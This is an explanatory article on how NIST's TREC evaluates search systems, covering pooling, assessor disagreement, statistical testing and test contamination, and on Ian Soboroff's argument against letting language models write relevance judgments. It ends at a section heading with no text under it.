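# Ian Soboroff on measuring the capabilities and trustworthiness of generative AI

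## Ian Soboroff and how TREC tests search systems

Ian Soboroff is a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. His field is information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that meet a person's need for information. He works mostly on evaluation, or how to tell whether one search system is better than another. His NIST staff profile, *Ian Soboroff (Fed)* (2019), lists him as leader of the Retrieval Group. The agency last updated that page in December 2022, but he was still writing for NIST in March 2026, when he and his colleague George Awad published its overview of the latest Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). His group organises TREC every year, along with the Text Analysis Conference and TRECVID, TREC's counterpart for video.

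Many of the systems that TREC tests now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some researchers also want to use these models to grade the systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues that a language model should not write the answer key used to score a search system. He first made the case in a keynote at a 2024 workshop, and NIST's list of his publications dates the article to February 2025. In a footnote he writes that the views are his own and not necessarily those of NIST or the US government, which matters because he also co-writes NIST's official accounts of TREC.

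### Why TREC began

By the time of the first TREC, in 1992, researchers had been testing retrieval methods for some thirty years. Donna Harman, who led the effort at NIST, wrote in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* that research groups had made no concerted effort to work on the same data and score their results in the same way, so nobody could properly compare methods from different laboratories. She also thought the field needed larger test collections. A favourite one, from the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, held 1,400 documents and 225 queries. Some promising techniques, such as searching by phrases, had repeatedly shown no gain on collections of that size, and Harman hoped that larger ones might show their value.

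TREC-1 gave 25 systems the same 742,611 documents, including newspaper articles, newswire reports and government notices. Getting so much text was hard in 1992. One of the people who compiled it recalled in Language Log's *TREC* (2025) that much of it arrived as truckloads of magnetic tape in incompatible formats.

The conference is now in its fourth decade. Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that 73 groups from 23 countries took part in 2025. Participation had fallen to 46 groups in 2023, the lowest since 1996. The 2025 groups worked on ten "tracks", each built around one kind of search task, such as finding a product in an online shop or a film whose title the searcher has forgotten. The most popular track was on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

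### Documents, topics, judgments and runs

A TREC evaluation uses a test collection, which consists of a document set, topics and relevance judgments. The document set is a fixed body of texts that resembles what a real searcher would face. A topic is a written statement of what somebody wants to know. Each team turns the topic into whatever query its system needs. The organisers keep topics separate from queries because they also want to compare different ways of building queries. A relevance judgment is a decision about whether a document helps to meet the need stated in a topic. TREC calls one system's output for all the topics a run.

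Topic 58 in TREC-1 concerned rail strikes and set strict criteria for relevance. An article had to name the place. If the strike was only threatened, the article had to report the status of the talks. If the strike had begun, the article also had to say how long the strike had lasted.

Somebody then has to decide which documents are relevant. Judging every document for each of the hundred topics in TREC-1 would have taken more than 74 million decisions, too many to make by hand. A random sample is little help, because relevant documents are so rare that the sample would have to be huge to include a couple of hundred of them. TREC adopted pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen had recommended to the British Library in 1975. In pooling, a person reads only the candidate documents that the competing systems find.

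Suppose that three invented systems search for articles on Topic 58, and that each returns five documents, best first:

| Rank | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 75 |
| 2 | 47 | 19 | 47 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 | 33 |
| 4 | 88 | 60 | 19 |
| 5 | 51 | 31 | 88 |

NIST sets a pool depth, here three, and takes the top three documents from each run, which makes nine entries. Document 47 appears three times and document 12 twice, so six documents remain after NIST removes the duplicates: 12, 19, 31, 33, 47 and 75. NIST sorts them by document number, and the list no longer shows which system found a document or how highly that system ranked it. An assessor, a person whom NIST hires and trains for this work, reads the six and judges 12, 19, 47 and 75 relevant. The assessor rejects document 31 because it is about something else, and document 33 because it describes a strike under way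 without giving its length. Nobody reads documents 51, 60 and 88, and the scoring treats all three as not relevant.

In TREC-1, assessors judged the top 100 documents from each run. The 33 runs for new topics could have supplied 3,300 different documents per topic, but many documents appeared in more than one run, so the average number of different documents was about 1,279.

The treatment of unread documents rests on the assumption that, if enough different systems contribute, nearly every relevant document will be near the top of at least one list. Researchers have had to test whether this assumption also holds for later systems, which did not contribute to the pool.

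The judgments make it possible to calculate precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Run C returned five documents, and three of them (75, 47 and 19) are relevant, so its precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The assessor found four relevant documents, so its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Document 19 counts as relevant even though run C ranked it below the pool depth, because run B had added it to the pool. No one judged document 88, so it counts against run C, although it might be relevant.

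Runs B and C have the same precision and recall, but a reader would probably prefer run B because its three relevant documents come first, second and third. Average precision gives such a ranking a higher score. It is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any the system missed, divided by the number of relevant documents. Run B gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Run C, with its third relevant document at rank four, gets (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, the mean of these scores over all topics, was the main measure in TREC's early years.

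### What the Cranfield model leaves out

TREC took its basic design, including a set of deliberate simplifications, from Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield, in England. In Soboroff's list of these simplifications, the documents and information needs never change, and every document is labeled relevant or not relevant to every query. A document is relevant if it is on topic, and its relevance does not depend on any other document. Each query gets one ranked list, and the relevance judgments are assumed to represent all users. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, adds that all relevant documents are treated as equally desirable.

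None of these assumptions holds in real searches. Someone who has read one article about a strike wants something different from the second, and ten copies of the same wire report are worth little more than one, yet a strict Cranfield test gives credit for all ten. An article can also be on topic but useless to the reader.

The argument for a simplified test is that it lets researchers control what varies. Laboratory tests cost less than studies of real users and make it easier to see why one method beat another. Voorhees points to many techniques that worked on test collections and then improved search systems in use. I find no sign that anyone at TREC mistakes the simplified test for real use.

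The first assumption to be dropped was that every document would be labelled, when pooling replaced complete labelling. Many TREC tracks have set out to loosen others. Some have let the document set grow during the test, some have followed a searcher through several queries, and a "novelty" track gave credit only for information the reader had not yet seen.

### The people who judge

Soboroff estimates that relevance judging for a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. NIST must also train and monitor them and write the software they use. According to Soboroff and Awad, most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts. Assessors also write topics. Banks, Over and Zhang describe a routine, in place since 1994, in which each assessor proposes ten candidate topics and searches the collection for documents on them. The assessor who wrote a topic normally judges its pool.

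That is not always possible. A 2025 track on multilingual reports used documents in Russian, Chinese, Arabic and English. NIST does not expect to find assessors fluent in all four, so several bilingual assessors shared each topic. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that the assessors could not match one another's thinking exactly.

Soboroff sees the expense as a reason to share it, and writes that evaluation campaigns are infrastructure for the field. In 2010, the research institute RTI International estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had invested in TREC brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. Voorhees quotes this estimate in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*.

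### When assessors disagree

For most topics, the relevance judgments are one person's opinion. Ellen Voorhees, who according to NIST managed TREC for most of her time at the agency, studied how much the choice of person matters. Her study, reported in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), is the main reason TREC can rely on a single assessor per topic.

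Voorhees used the topics of TREC-4, whose authors had already judged the pools. Two more assessors independently judged a sample of each pool, made up of up to 200 documents that the topic's author had judged relevant and up to 200 that the author had judged not relevant. Fourteen assessors took part in all, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*. Voorhees dropped one topic because a second assessor found nothing relevant to it, which left 48.

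The assessors disagreed a great deal. Voorhees measured their agreement by overlap, the number of documents both people accept divided by the number at least one accepts. Overlap with the topic's author was 0.42 for one set of second opinions and 0.49 for the other. These figures overstate agreement, because her samples contained most of the documents the topic authors had accepted but only about a seventh of those they had rejected, and so missed many chances to disagree. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a re-analysis of her data, puts overlap across the whole pool at about 0.30 and 0.35.

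Voorhees then tested how this affected the ranking of the systems. With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3^48 possible answer keys, so she used a sample. She ranked the TREC-4 runs by mean average precision under each key and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings. The mean, given in NIST's *Consistency*, was 0.938, which means that about three pairs in a hundred changed places, or roughly 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection. Other measures, query sets and kinds of assessor gave similar results.

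The rail-strike example helps to show how assessors can disagree often with little effect on how runs rank overall. Suppose a more lenient assessor accepts document 33. There are now five relevant documents, and run C has found four of them, so its average precision rises from 0.69 to 0.80. Run B's falls from 0.75 to 0.60. That one decision reverses the order of the two runs on this topic. But a lenient decision on the next topic may just as easily help run B, and over several dozen topics these effects largely cancel out.

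Assessors' errors do not always cancel out. In TREC's legal track, where people had done much of the searching by hand, correcting those errors changed the relative scores considerably. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a TREC collection from 2019, which had short passages, four grades of relevance and no explanation of what the searcher wanted beyond the query. Eight retrieval researchers supplied new judgments, two sets for each of the 43 topics. Agreement was poor, but the order of systems again held up well, with a tau of 0.897 when the team mixed old and new judgments and 0.879 with the new ones alone. However, some systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved considerably in the ranking, often downwards. The team suspects that years of development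 against one set of judgments have fitted some systems to the opinions of the people who made those judgments.

Voorhees's result supports comparisons between systems but not the scores themselves, which change whenever the assessor changes, as run C's did. In her lecture slides, Voorhees says that the absolute value of a score is not meaningful and that comparing scores from two different TREC collections is invalid. A system that scores 0.6 on one collection may well be better than one that scores 0.7 on another, and the only way to find out is to run both on the same collection. Even a perfect 1.0 is the wrong standard, since people do not reach it when other people judge their work. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite her figure for the practical upper bound, 65% precision at 65% recall, which is the level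 at which human assessors agree with one another.

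## When a benchmark comparison holds up

A comparison of two systems on the same collection can still be unfair. One may find relevant documents that nobody judged. The gap between their scores may come from the choice of topics. Both may score so near the maximum that the test cannot separate them, or one may have been trained on the answers.

### Systems that came after the pool

A test collection is reusable if it also fairly scores systems that took no part in building it. A later system may get no credit for finding relevant documents that no assessor read.

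In 1998 Justin Zobel published a way to check for this, now known as the leave-out-uniques test. It estimates how a run would have scored if it had not contributed to the pool. The tester removes from the official judgments every relevant document that only this run brought into the pool, then scores the run again. In the rail-strike example, only run C brought document 75 into the pool. Removing it leaves three relevant documents, and run C's average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.33. Run A's rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which puts it ahead of run C.

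A run's score depends much less on its own contribution when the pool draws on dozens of runs rather than three. Soboroff and Awad recount Zobel's finding that a run's unique documents raised its score in TREC-5 by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most, and in TREC-3 by 2.2% on average. Zobel and Harman each found that the early pools had missed some relevant documents, mostly for topics that already had many relevant documents. These gaps affected all runs about equally, so they did little to distort comparisons.

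*Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) describes a version of the test that leaves out a whole team. It removes the relevant documents that only one team found, ranks all the runs again, and checks how far that team's runs fall. Runs from one team tend to be alike, so this comes closer to a collection built without the team. A large fall reveals a real problem, but a small one is weaker evidence that the collection is reusable, because the test can only use systems that existed when NIST built the collection.

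Pool depth matters more as collections grow. Documents that contain the topic's words tend to fill the top of most rankings. In the early collections, a pool 100 documents deep also included relevant documents that used other words. In a much larger collection, the same depth may not reach those documents, and a system that is good at finding them then scores badly. In a 2007 paper, Soboroff and three co-authors found this bias in a collection that TREC built in 2005.

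Looking for relevant documents where they are easiest to find can also produce bias. In 2017 TREC tried a method that chooses the next document to judge from the runs that have been finding relevant documents most often. Voorhees tested such a method on older data, with an average of 300 judgments per topic. One topic had 324 relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. That run supplied a third of the relevant documents in the resulting answer key and crowded out other runs. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, which is not always the largest set.

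Some researchers doubted that collections from the 1990s could be used to score neural systems fairly, since these systems learn from examples and can match a document to a query that uses different words. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, using the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. It was one of TREC's most expensive collections, with 86,830 judgments from pools 100 deep. They added five new runs to the 129 original ones, three from neural systems and two based on BM25, a standard formula for matching words.

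The team then pooled the top 50 documents from the new runs and from 52 old runs that had never contributed to the pool. TREC assessors judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before and found only 158 relevant. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents across all 50 topics. The rankings of the 134 runs with and without the new judgments had a Kendall's tau of 0.9933 for mean average precision and 0.9991 for precision in the top ten. Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic where most systems did very badly, a neural run climbed 53 places when its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

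This is good evidence that TREC-8 is reusable, but it does not settle whether other collections are. The neural runs were not very strong. The best ranked 52nd, and the other two did worse than plain BM25, probably because they were trained on web passages and not adapted to these documents. A better neural system might find more of the relevant documents that no assessor has read. Voorhees and colleagues accept this, but they think such a system is unlikely to be scored unfairly, because that would also require it to rank many of its new finds above most of the known relevant documents.

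TREC-8 also benefited from people who had searched it by hand. Their runs were the only ones to find 1,131 of its 4,728 relevant documents. When the team removed those documents and pooled the new runs instead, it recovered fewer than 100 of them, though the ranking of systems hardly changed. TREC-8's good result can't be assumed to hold for a collection with shallow pools and no manual searches.

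### The luck of the topics

Even a fair collection covers only a sample of what people might search for, and a different fifty topics would give different scores. According to Voorhees, the choice of topic affects a score more than the choice of system does.

Suppose two systems, X and Y, run on the same 50 topics, and Y's mean average precision is 0.03 higher. The difference in average precision varies across topics with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error, which estimates how much the mean difference would typically vary with the random choice of topics, is 0.12/√50, or about 0.017. Dividing the mean difference by its standard error gives t = 1.77, which is below the threshold of about 2.01 for significance at the usual 5% level with 50 topics. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.03 ± 2.01 × 0.017, or −0.004 to 0.064. Because the interval includes zero, the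 test does not establish that Y is better.

Now suppose the test had 200 topics, with the same mean and standard deviation. The standard error halves to about 0.0085, t doubles to 3.54, and the interval shrinks to between 0.013 and 0.047. Y is very probably better, but its lead is still only 0.03, and a person using the two systems might never notice it.

In *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures*, Soboroff (2014) points out that a statistically significant result need not be large, and that researchers can usually get significance by adding topics. Rejecting the idea that two systems are exactly equal also doesn't support any other conclusion about them. Instead of significance tests, he prefers confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is.

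He also checked whether the 95% intervals contain the actual mean about 95% of the time. One TREC-8 run had a mean average precision of 0.2175, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.286. Soboroff drew 1,000 random samples of fifty scores from the run's fifty topic scores, allowing repeats, and computed an interval from each sample. The run's actual mean fell inside 91.9% of them. Across eight collections, three of the four interval methods he tried averaged 94% or 95%, and the fourth averaged 90%. The methods did badly mainly for runs that scored zero on most topics.

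The interval for that TREC-8 run extends about 0.07 either side of the mean, so comparing two such intervals by eye is a crude way to judge a lead of 0.03. Some topics are hard for every system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each topic removes much of that shared variation. Soboroff notes that an interval on the difference would be narrower for this reason, and the comparison of X and Y above uses that kind of interval.

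Testing on several collections also guards against luck, but raw scores from different collections are not comparable. In *Meta-Analysis for Retrieval Experiments Involving Multiple Test Collections*, Soboroff (2018) used meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine trials. Analysts often express each result as an effect size, such as the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. For X and Y that is 0.03/0.12, or 0.25. Suppose two more collections of 50 topics each give 0.20 and 0.27. None of the three results is significant alone, but their average is 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.40, which is fair evidence that Y is better. A careful analyst would check the calculation's assumption that Y's true advantage is the same on all three collections.

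Benchmarks for language models raise the same problem, with questions in place of topics. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST in February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and four colleagues (not including Soboroff) separate two things that a single accuracy figure can mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

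A model's performance on the wider population of questions is more uncertain than its performance on a fixed benchmark, because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder. With a fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different tries. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population, as NIST's *New Report* points out in its summary of the work. Evaluators often report one figure without making clear whether it describes the benchmark or the wider population.

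Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treat the questions as a random draw from a larger set. The team tried the method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. That precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

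The method also reveals patterns that an average score doesn't show. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, a model tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. Its answers to the logic questions varied more between tries, so a single try at each would be weaker evidence of what it can do. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models.

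### When the test is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In retrieval, this can happen because a collection holds too many relevant documents, as in TREC's Deep Learning track, which tests neural methods. The track's 2021 document set was 3.7 times as large as the previous one. Assessors judged an average of 229 documents per topic, and for 40 of the 57 topics they found more than half of the judged documents relevant.

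If a topic has 600 relevant documents and the assessors only have time to find 200, the other 400 count as wrong answers. This makes recall meaningless, even for the systems whose results formed the pool. Any decent system can also fill its top ten with relevant documents, so nearly every system has a top-ten precision of 1.0. In *Too many Relevants*, Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) found both problems in the 2021 collection and judged it not reusable. The usual checks on a collection's quality failed too, because they depend on the same scores.

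A test collection can be reliable even when a high share of its judged documents are relevant. In TREC-COVID, a collection of research articles built during the pandemic, nearly three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, and the collection still passed its stability tests. Voorhees attributes this partly to assessors having read about 1% of the whole collection for some topics, a very large share by TREC's standards. Few organisers have the resources to do that. Soboroff advises choosing topics with few relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues provisionally suggest defining "relevant" to match the ranking people actually want, since there are fewer relevant documents to find if only the most useful ones count.

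TREC's Million LLM track in 2025 tested whether a system could pick the right language model for a question, on the assumption that models will become more specialised. Its organisers asked NIST for questions that current models did not answer well. An assessor wrote a question and sent it to three current models. If any of them gave a satisfactory answer, the assessor changed the question and tried again, until all three failed. Six groups submitted 19 runs.

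This procedure produces a test that leaves models room to improve, though newer ones may soon answer the questions easily. But it also limits the conclusions that the scores support. The questions are hard for those three models in particular, so comparing one of them with a fourth model would favour the fourth. The failure rate on these questions also doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary ones, because the assessors threw out every version that a model could answer.

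Test questions can also become easy for a model that has trained on them. *2025 Million LLM Track* (March 2026), a NIST data page, offers the final questions for download, together with answers written by people and by models. Anyone training a new model can now include both in the training data, on purpose or by accident.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. TREC has published its topics, documents and judgments for decades for researchers to use. In his article on relevance judgments, Soboroff warns that new models might have been trained on these exact combinations of topic, document and judgment, and might use them when they search. He presents this as a possibility because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. A model that has memorized the judgments for a topic can rank the relevant documents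 first without being any better at search.

Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004, uses the same documents as TREC-8 but has more topics. Researchers have reported results on it for two decades, sometimes comparing their systems only with weak ones. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) reviewed the papers published on it from 2005 to 2018 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. In 60% of them, the best result was worse than that of a freely available word-matching system with no tuning.

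Recent results are much better. *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks* (Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury, 2026) analysed 143 publications that used Robust04 or the 2020 Deep Learning collection. It measured systems by nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results and gives more credit for more relevant documents and higher positions. On the 2020 collection, recent systems that include a language model scored 8.8% higher than the best system at TREC that year. On Robust04, the gain since 2023 was about 20%.

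Staudinger and colleagues then adapted a contamination-detection method to systems that re-rank documents, and found measurable contamination in both collections. Scores fell when they left out the contaminated topics, but the confidence intervals were wide, and they could not tell whether the gains came from better methods or from memorization.

Leaving out contaminated topics increases the effect of chance on the score. Dropping 20 of the 50 topics in the example of X and Y would raise the standard error from 0.017 to 0.022. A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because the contaminated topics may have been easier than the rest. Scoring systems from before language models on the same reduced set would help, because those systems cannot have memorised anything. If their scores fell just as much, memorisation would be a poor explanation.

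A November 2026 experiment shows how hard it is to rule out contamination using the results alone. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) tests its method only on Robust04 and acknowledges that its language model may have been trained on the collection. In defence, it notes that the method did not consistently beat BM25 on queries made from the topics' titles and descriptions, as it might have if the model had memorised the answers. That is some reassurance, but memorisation could still have helped on the queries where the method did beat BM25.

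Contamination may distort rankings less than scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026) re-analyzed public test results and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. Even if their finding also holds for retrieval, it would mainly support comparisons between language models. The gains on Robust04 are measured against older systems that had no chance to learn the answers, so an inflated score directly inflates the gain.

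A system can also fit a test too closely without training on it. Parry and colleagues suspect this has happened with some systems on the 2019 Deep Learning collection. They counted 32 papers citing that track at just two conferences in 2024.

New, unpublished topics are the best protection against both problems, and TREC's assessors write them for most of its tracks. NIST also announced AITE in July 2026, a program that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot see, as the business news site PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But when test data is secret, outside researchers cannot check the judgments for mistakes or use them to find out why a system failed.

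## Soboroff's case against letting language models write the answer key

New topics protect a test against memorised answers, but somebody has to judge the documents for each one, which is the slow and costly part of building a collection. A large language model could do this far more cheaply. The usual method is to prompt it with a topic and a document and ask for a relevance grade. At the workshop where Soboroff gave his keynote, teams were competing at using models to reproduce human judgments from TREC's Deep Learning track. He advised against building TREC-style evaluations this way.

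### Why no system can beat the key

Soboroff starts by claiming that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. A search system predicts which documents are relevant to a topic. An assessor does too, but with better information, because the assessor reads the document and often wrote the topic. In effect, the assessor predicts that the document would belong in a hypothetical report. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as true and scores the other against it. The calculation would work just as well if the system's output were the key and the assessor were being tested, so a score measures only agreement with the key.

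Soboroff also argues that if people believed a language model was a good judge of relevance, they would use it as the search system. It could label every document in the collection and return the relevant ones. This was too slow to be practical in 2024, but he expects better hardware and smaller models to make it fast enough.

He then states the limit as a theorem. A test collection is a triple C = {D, S, R}, where D is the set of documents, S is the set of search needs, and R gives the relevant documents for each need. A system A produces a ranking A(s, D) of the documents for a need s. A measure E(A, R), such as average precision, turns the ranking and the judgments into a number. The ideal ranking A* puts every document that R lists as relevant ahead of all the others:

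A*(s, D) = (+, +, +, …, −, −, −)

According to the theorem, E(A, R) ≤ E(A*, R) for every ranking A. To score higher than A*, a ranking would have to get credit for a relevant document that A* left out. If R lists that document, A* was not ideal, and if R does not list it, the document adds nothing to the score. The theorem is close to a definition, since the usual measures give their highest score to A*.

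Suppose a language model writes the answer key for one topic and lists ten documents as relevant, but only eight are. System P copies that list, so its precision is 1.0, although two of its documents are irrelevant. System Q returns ten relevant documents, including the eight that the model got right. The other two aren't in the key, so Q scores 0.8. A perfect judge would have given P 0.8 and Q 1.0.

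Soboroff expects this to happen in practice because developers build search systems from the same models that would write the keys. A system that improves on its own model finds relevant documents missing from the key and loses points for them. When a better model arrives, it will score below the old one. In a footnote, he jokes that developers would then throw the new model away and nobody would have to worry about new models again.

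### The experiment with random judgments

Soboroff had seen an automatic answer key fail in this way more than twenty years earlier. Voorhees had found that assessors could disagree a great deal without much effect on the ranking of systems. This surprised Soboroff, and he wondered how random the judgments could get before the ranking broke down. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) took pools from past TRECs, randomly labelled some of the documents relevant, and scored the runs against those labels.

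The new rankings somewhat resembled the official ones. Over five TRECs, rankings from one version of the method had a Kendall's tau between 0.39 and 0.52 with the official rankings, where unrelated rankings would average about zero. Most systems ranked roughly where they had officially, but the best systems ranked among the worst.

Aslam and Savell offered an explanation in their 2003 paper, *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*. They calculated the overlap between each pair of systems' results, as Voorhees had for pairs of assessors, then averaged the overlaps to find how similar each system was to all the others. These averages required no relevance judgments, yet they ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the random key had, with a tau of 0.75 to 0.86. Aslam and Savell concluded that the random-key experiment had measured the systems' popularity rather than their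 performance.

The effect is clearest in a version of the experiment that entered each document in the draw once for every system that had found it. A document that eleven systems returned was eleven times as likely to be drawn as one that a single system returned. Popularity is a fair clue to relevance. Soboroff reports that in TREC-8, an average of 11 systems found each relevant document and 3 found each non-relevant one. But a system can differ from the others because it is bad or because it finds good documents that they miss, and the random key penalised both kinds of system.

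The method underrates the best systems on some data sets but not on others. Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues (2010), in *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, tried it on sixteen TREC data sets. It placed the best system 113th of 129 on TREC-8, but first of 66 on a 2007 genomics collection. The worst errors involved runs that looked least like the rest because people had put a great deal of work into them.

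### "Super-human" scores and other exceptions

Soboroff extends the theorem to every test that compares a system's output with a "gold standard", including machine learning benchmarks. When developers report "super-human" performance on such a benchmark, he writes, they are looking at measurement error. A model that did better than the people who wrote the key would sometimes give different answers, and the benchmark would mark those answers wrong.

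Soboroff limits this claim to tests on which the people compared with the model also wrote the answers. A model can beat most candidates in a standardised exam, because the candidates did not write the answer key. He says the same of analogies and complex maths problems. Computer-checked proofs need no human key, because the checking program accepts any valid proof, including one that no person had found. Relevance has no comparable check. A system might agree with an assessor more closely than a second assessor does, but Soboroff would not count that as beating a human, because neither assessor's opinion is absolutely correct.

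He also accepts machine-made judgments when the judge has information about relevance that the systems being tested lack. In 2007 he and three colleagues, led by Stefan Büttcher, trained a classifier on TREC's human judgments and used it to label documents that the assessors had not read. The systems had no such examples of relevant documents for the test topics. A language model fine-tuned on such judgments would have the same advantage over systems that use the untuned model, at least until the judgments end up in a newer model's training data.

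### When the ceiling changes the ranking

The theorem also applies to human keys, as Soboroff says. An assessor who makes mistakes will mark down a system that avoids them. Soboroff prefers human keys because search systems exist to extend what people can do, which makes human performance the right ideal. But a limit on scores does not by itself rank systems in the wrong order. If a model's key lists 200 documents for a topic and 160 of them are truly relevant, an excellent system can fill its top ten from those 160 and score a precision of 1.0, the same as a copy of the key.

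A flawed key may or may not misrank systems, depending on whether the judge and the systems make the same mistakes. Soboroff does not calculate this, but simple arithmetic shows it. Let p be the true precision of a system's top ten, a the share of its relevant documents that the judge accepts, and b the share of its irrelevant documents that the judge wrongly accepts. The measured precision is pa + (1 − p)b.

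Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.3 for every system. A system with a true precision of 0.6 scores 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, and one with a true precision of 0.7 scores 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. The gap has shrunk, but the order is right. Now suppose the weaker system uses the judge's model to choose its documents. The judge also accepts most of its mistakes, so its b rises to 0.8. It then scores 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86, higher than the better system's 0.72.

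A second reason to prefer human assessors is that their mistakes usually have little to do with how any particular system works. This helps to explain why Voorhees's rankings stayed stable despite so much disagreement among assessors. When language models are the judges, only experiments can show how many errors they share with the systems they evaluate.

### Evidence that the rankings agree

Microsoft was already using language models as judges before Soboroff gave his keynote. Paul Thomas and colleagues reported in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) that since late 2022 Bing had relied on the models, together with expert human labellers, for most of the measurements it made without live users. The team found the models' labels more accurate than those of its outside labellers, faster to produce and much cheaper. When an audience member at the workshop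 asked whether such labels might be useful despite their flaws, Soboroff agreed that they could serve as noisy training data. He noted that in Microsoft's hierarchy of judgments they matched those of crowd workers, near the bottom, and did not surpass those of a trained team.

Another reply accepts that a judge is a kind of search system, but a slow one. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that Charles Clarke of the University of Waterloo co-wrote, points out that a search engine has to answer within a fraction of a second. A judge has no such limit, so it can compare documents with one another and refine the query. Its answer can then show how much quality a system loses by responding in 100 milliseconds instead of 500. This is a sensible use of a model as a key, since the judge has a real advantage and nobody expects the fast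 system to beat it. It does not help with testing a system that takes as long as the judge, and the chapter concedes that somebody must still evaluate the slow search.

Soboroff then helped to test automatic judging at TREC itself. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with seven others, compared four ways of judging the retrieval part of the 2024 RAG track. The track had 301 topics and 77 runs from 19 teams. The organisers took the topics from recent Bing searches to reduce the risk that a model had seen judgments for them. The automatic judge, UMBRELA, was an open-source reproduction of Microsoft's method. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to answering it).

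| Method | What the assessor saw | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | The whole pool | 27 |
| Filtering | Passages that UMBRELA graded above 0, without the grades | 29 |
| Post-editing | Passages that UMBRELA graded above 0, with the grades, to correct | 30 |
| Fully automatic | Nothing; UMBRELA's grades stood | 301 |

On the 27 fully manual topics, the rankings of runs under UMBRELA's key and the assessors' key had a tau of 0.890 for nDCG over the top 20 passages, 0.944 for nDCG over the top 100, and 0.929 for recall over the top 100. A tau of 0.890 means that about one pair of runs in eighteen is ordered differently under the two keys. Parry and colleagues found similar agreement when they replaced one group of human judges with another, though on a different collection. Agreement on single topics was much weaker, with an average tau of 0.553 for the top 20.

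UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of the passages it gave the top grade of 3, the assessors also gave 263 a 3 but gave 384 only a 2. For a question about what Marius changed in Rome, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a list of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor judged the passage not relevant.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual judging for ranking runs, and that adding people to the automatic process had no obvious benefit. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because each method that involved assessors covered different topics, so the team could not compare a hybrid key with a fully manual one on the same topics. The team also did not have a second assessor for each topic, so it could not tell whether another person would have agreed with the first more than UMBRELA did.

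Somewhat surprisingly, Soboroff's name is on a paper that cites his own article as the opposing view. The paper's conclusion that automatic judgments can replace manual ones goes against his advice, but its results do not refute his argument. They show that a language model judge from 2024 ranked systems from that year much as people did, and few of those systems contained a judge of the same kind.

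### Systems that contain the judge

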